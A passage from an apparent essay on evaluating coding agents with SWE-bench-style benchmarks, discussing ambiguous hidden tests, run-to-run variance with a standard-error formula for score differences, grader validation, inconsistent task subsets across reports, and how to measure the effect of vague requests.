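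This works when the readings are few and known in advance. Nobody can list every reasonable column name, so a test for `report.csv` should look for the value 5.0 in any column, or the request should specify the name. But a looser test may accept wrong programs, which METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) suggests is already a problem, and a more detailed request may give away the solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* never loosened a test, and it discarded tasks when completing the instructions would have revealed how the developers wrote their fix.

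Researchers also need to run each version several times and report how uncertain the difference is. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* experiment with three models in three harnesses, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Almost all the remaining variation was from run to run.

For one run of each version on n tasks, let b be the number of tasks the model solved only in the original version and c the number it solved only in the altered one. The loss is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

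√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In the earlier example, a score fell from 80 to 70 out of 100 tasks. If the model lost ten tasks and gained none, the standard error is 3.0 points and the 95% interval for the loss runs from about 4 to 16 points. If it lost twenty and gained ten, the standard error is 5.4 points and the interval runs from about −1 to 21, so the alteration may have had no effect. With several runs, researchers can average the results for each task and then calculate the interval from the differences between tasks. Treating every run as a separate task would make the interval too narrow.

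Finally, a published score needs a description of the harness, the grading software and the tasks used. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), researchers tested their own grader by submitting the known correct patch for each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. The grader rejected 23 of them. Without this check, the researchers would have counted all 23 as failures by the model. A similar check and a look at the raw answers might have explained GPT-4's strange losses in Orchid.

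Even the set of tasks can differ between reports that name the same benchmark. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in its evaluations, and it substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026 (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). *One to More, More to One* (2026) uses 618 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) points out that the original SWE-bench paper doesn't identify a version of either the dataset or the grader.

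### Whether cleaning removes what real work contains

Real users write vague requests, and few would include the requirements that *SWE-Bench Pro V2* added. A cleaned benchmark therefore arguably leaves out a large part of a programmer's job. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the cleaned tasks, but it is unlikely to succeed as often on one-line requests from a colleague.

The objection is right about what a clean score means, but it doesn't justify keeping the unfair tests. A colleague who wanted `avg_order` and received `mean` would probably accept the file or ask for a new heading. A hidden test rejects the file and gives no credit to an agent that asked a sensible question or explained its choice, so a benchmark with such tests includes ambiguous requests without measuring how well a model deals with them.

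A cleaned benchmark can also keep vague requests when the nearby code resolves the ambiguity. These requests are fair, and they test whether an agent reads its context. In its review of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI gave its agents access to each project so that they could tell such requests from those that depend on details nobody could infer.

For the rest, researchers can measure the effect of ambiguity separately by running each task with the full request, with a vague one, and with a vague one plus a user who answers questions, as *Ambig-SWE* does. Suppose an agent solves 90% of tasks in the first setting, 55% in the second and 80% in the third. The missing information lowers its score by 35 percentage points, and asking questions recovers 25 of them. A single score on a mixture of clear and vague tasks would not show either effect.
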